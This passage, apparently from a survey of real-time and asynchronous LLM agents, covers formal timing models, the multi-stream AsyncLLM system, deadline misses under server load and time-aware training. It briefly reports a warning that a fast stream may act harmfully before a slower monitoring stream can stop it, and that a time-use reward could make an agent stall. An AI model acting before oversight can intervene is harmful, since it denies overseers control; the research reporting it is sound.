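In Li, Cao and colleagues' formal model, the agent may begin any number of actions or none at each tick of the clock, and the environment may produce any number of observations or none. Thinking is what the agent does between actions, while the state keeps changing. They don't claim that the model can describe anything that an ordinary decision process with a larger state can't. Its advantage is that a designer doesn't have to include the timing in the definition of the state.

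Some agents have no single context to append to. In *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) describe AsyncLLM, a system they built for existing models without further training. It runs several streams of text at once, and the streams read each other's internal memory as it grows. The researchers point out that the resulting memory doesn't match any run in which the model reads the same tokens one after another. A rule that adds one token to the end of one text therefore can't describe this memory.

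The design still works fairly well. On 34 tasks that involved watching a system's logs for faults, an AsyncLLM agent answered 19 correctly after seeing an average of 55% of the events, while an agent that read everything before answering got 21 right. Yakushev and colleagues also warn that a fast stream may carry out a harmful action before a slower stream that reasons or monitors can stop it.

### Tokens, seconds and control of the clock

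Schneider and colleagues tested one model with 4 billion parameters in flat games with a handful of possible moves. Their training schedule ends at the speed the agent is meant for, so each speed apparently needs its own training run. It remains an open question whether one agent could adjust to a road that is quiet in the morning and busy in the evening.

Counting tokens omits much of what makes real time unpredictable. Barazandeh and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on a single graphics processor and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. Total output tripled, but each answer came more slowly, and the number of tokens that fit within a 45-second deadline fell from 1,500 to about 600. The share of thinking answers that met the deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. An agent that has learned to stop after a certain number of tokens would badly misjudge its time on a busy server.

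Tools add delays that don't depend on how many tokens a model generates. In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models of different sizes the same number of seconds to play text adventures. When the game responded at once, an 8-billion-parameter model could beat a 32-billion-parameter one because it made more moves. When the game took about 50 seconds to respond to each move, both models had time for a similar number of moves, and the larger one did better. The right amount of thought per move therefore depends on how slow the tools are, which the agent may learn only by using them.

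Ma and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on elapsed time and gave it a tool for checking the clock. When they allowed it three quarters of its usual time on competition mathematics, it finished 53% of problems in time, compared with 30% for the ordinary Qwen3-8B. Their reward includes a bonus for correct answers that use more of the available time. This suits an exam, but it would encourage an agent standing in traffic to delay moving for as long as it could.

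The gradual schedule is the hardest part to use outside a game, because the trainer has to be able to slow the world down. A driving simulator can run at a tenth of normal speed while the agent learns, but real traffic can't, so the agent would depend on the simulator correctly modelling how other drivers behave while the agent thinks.
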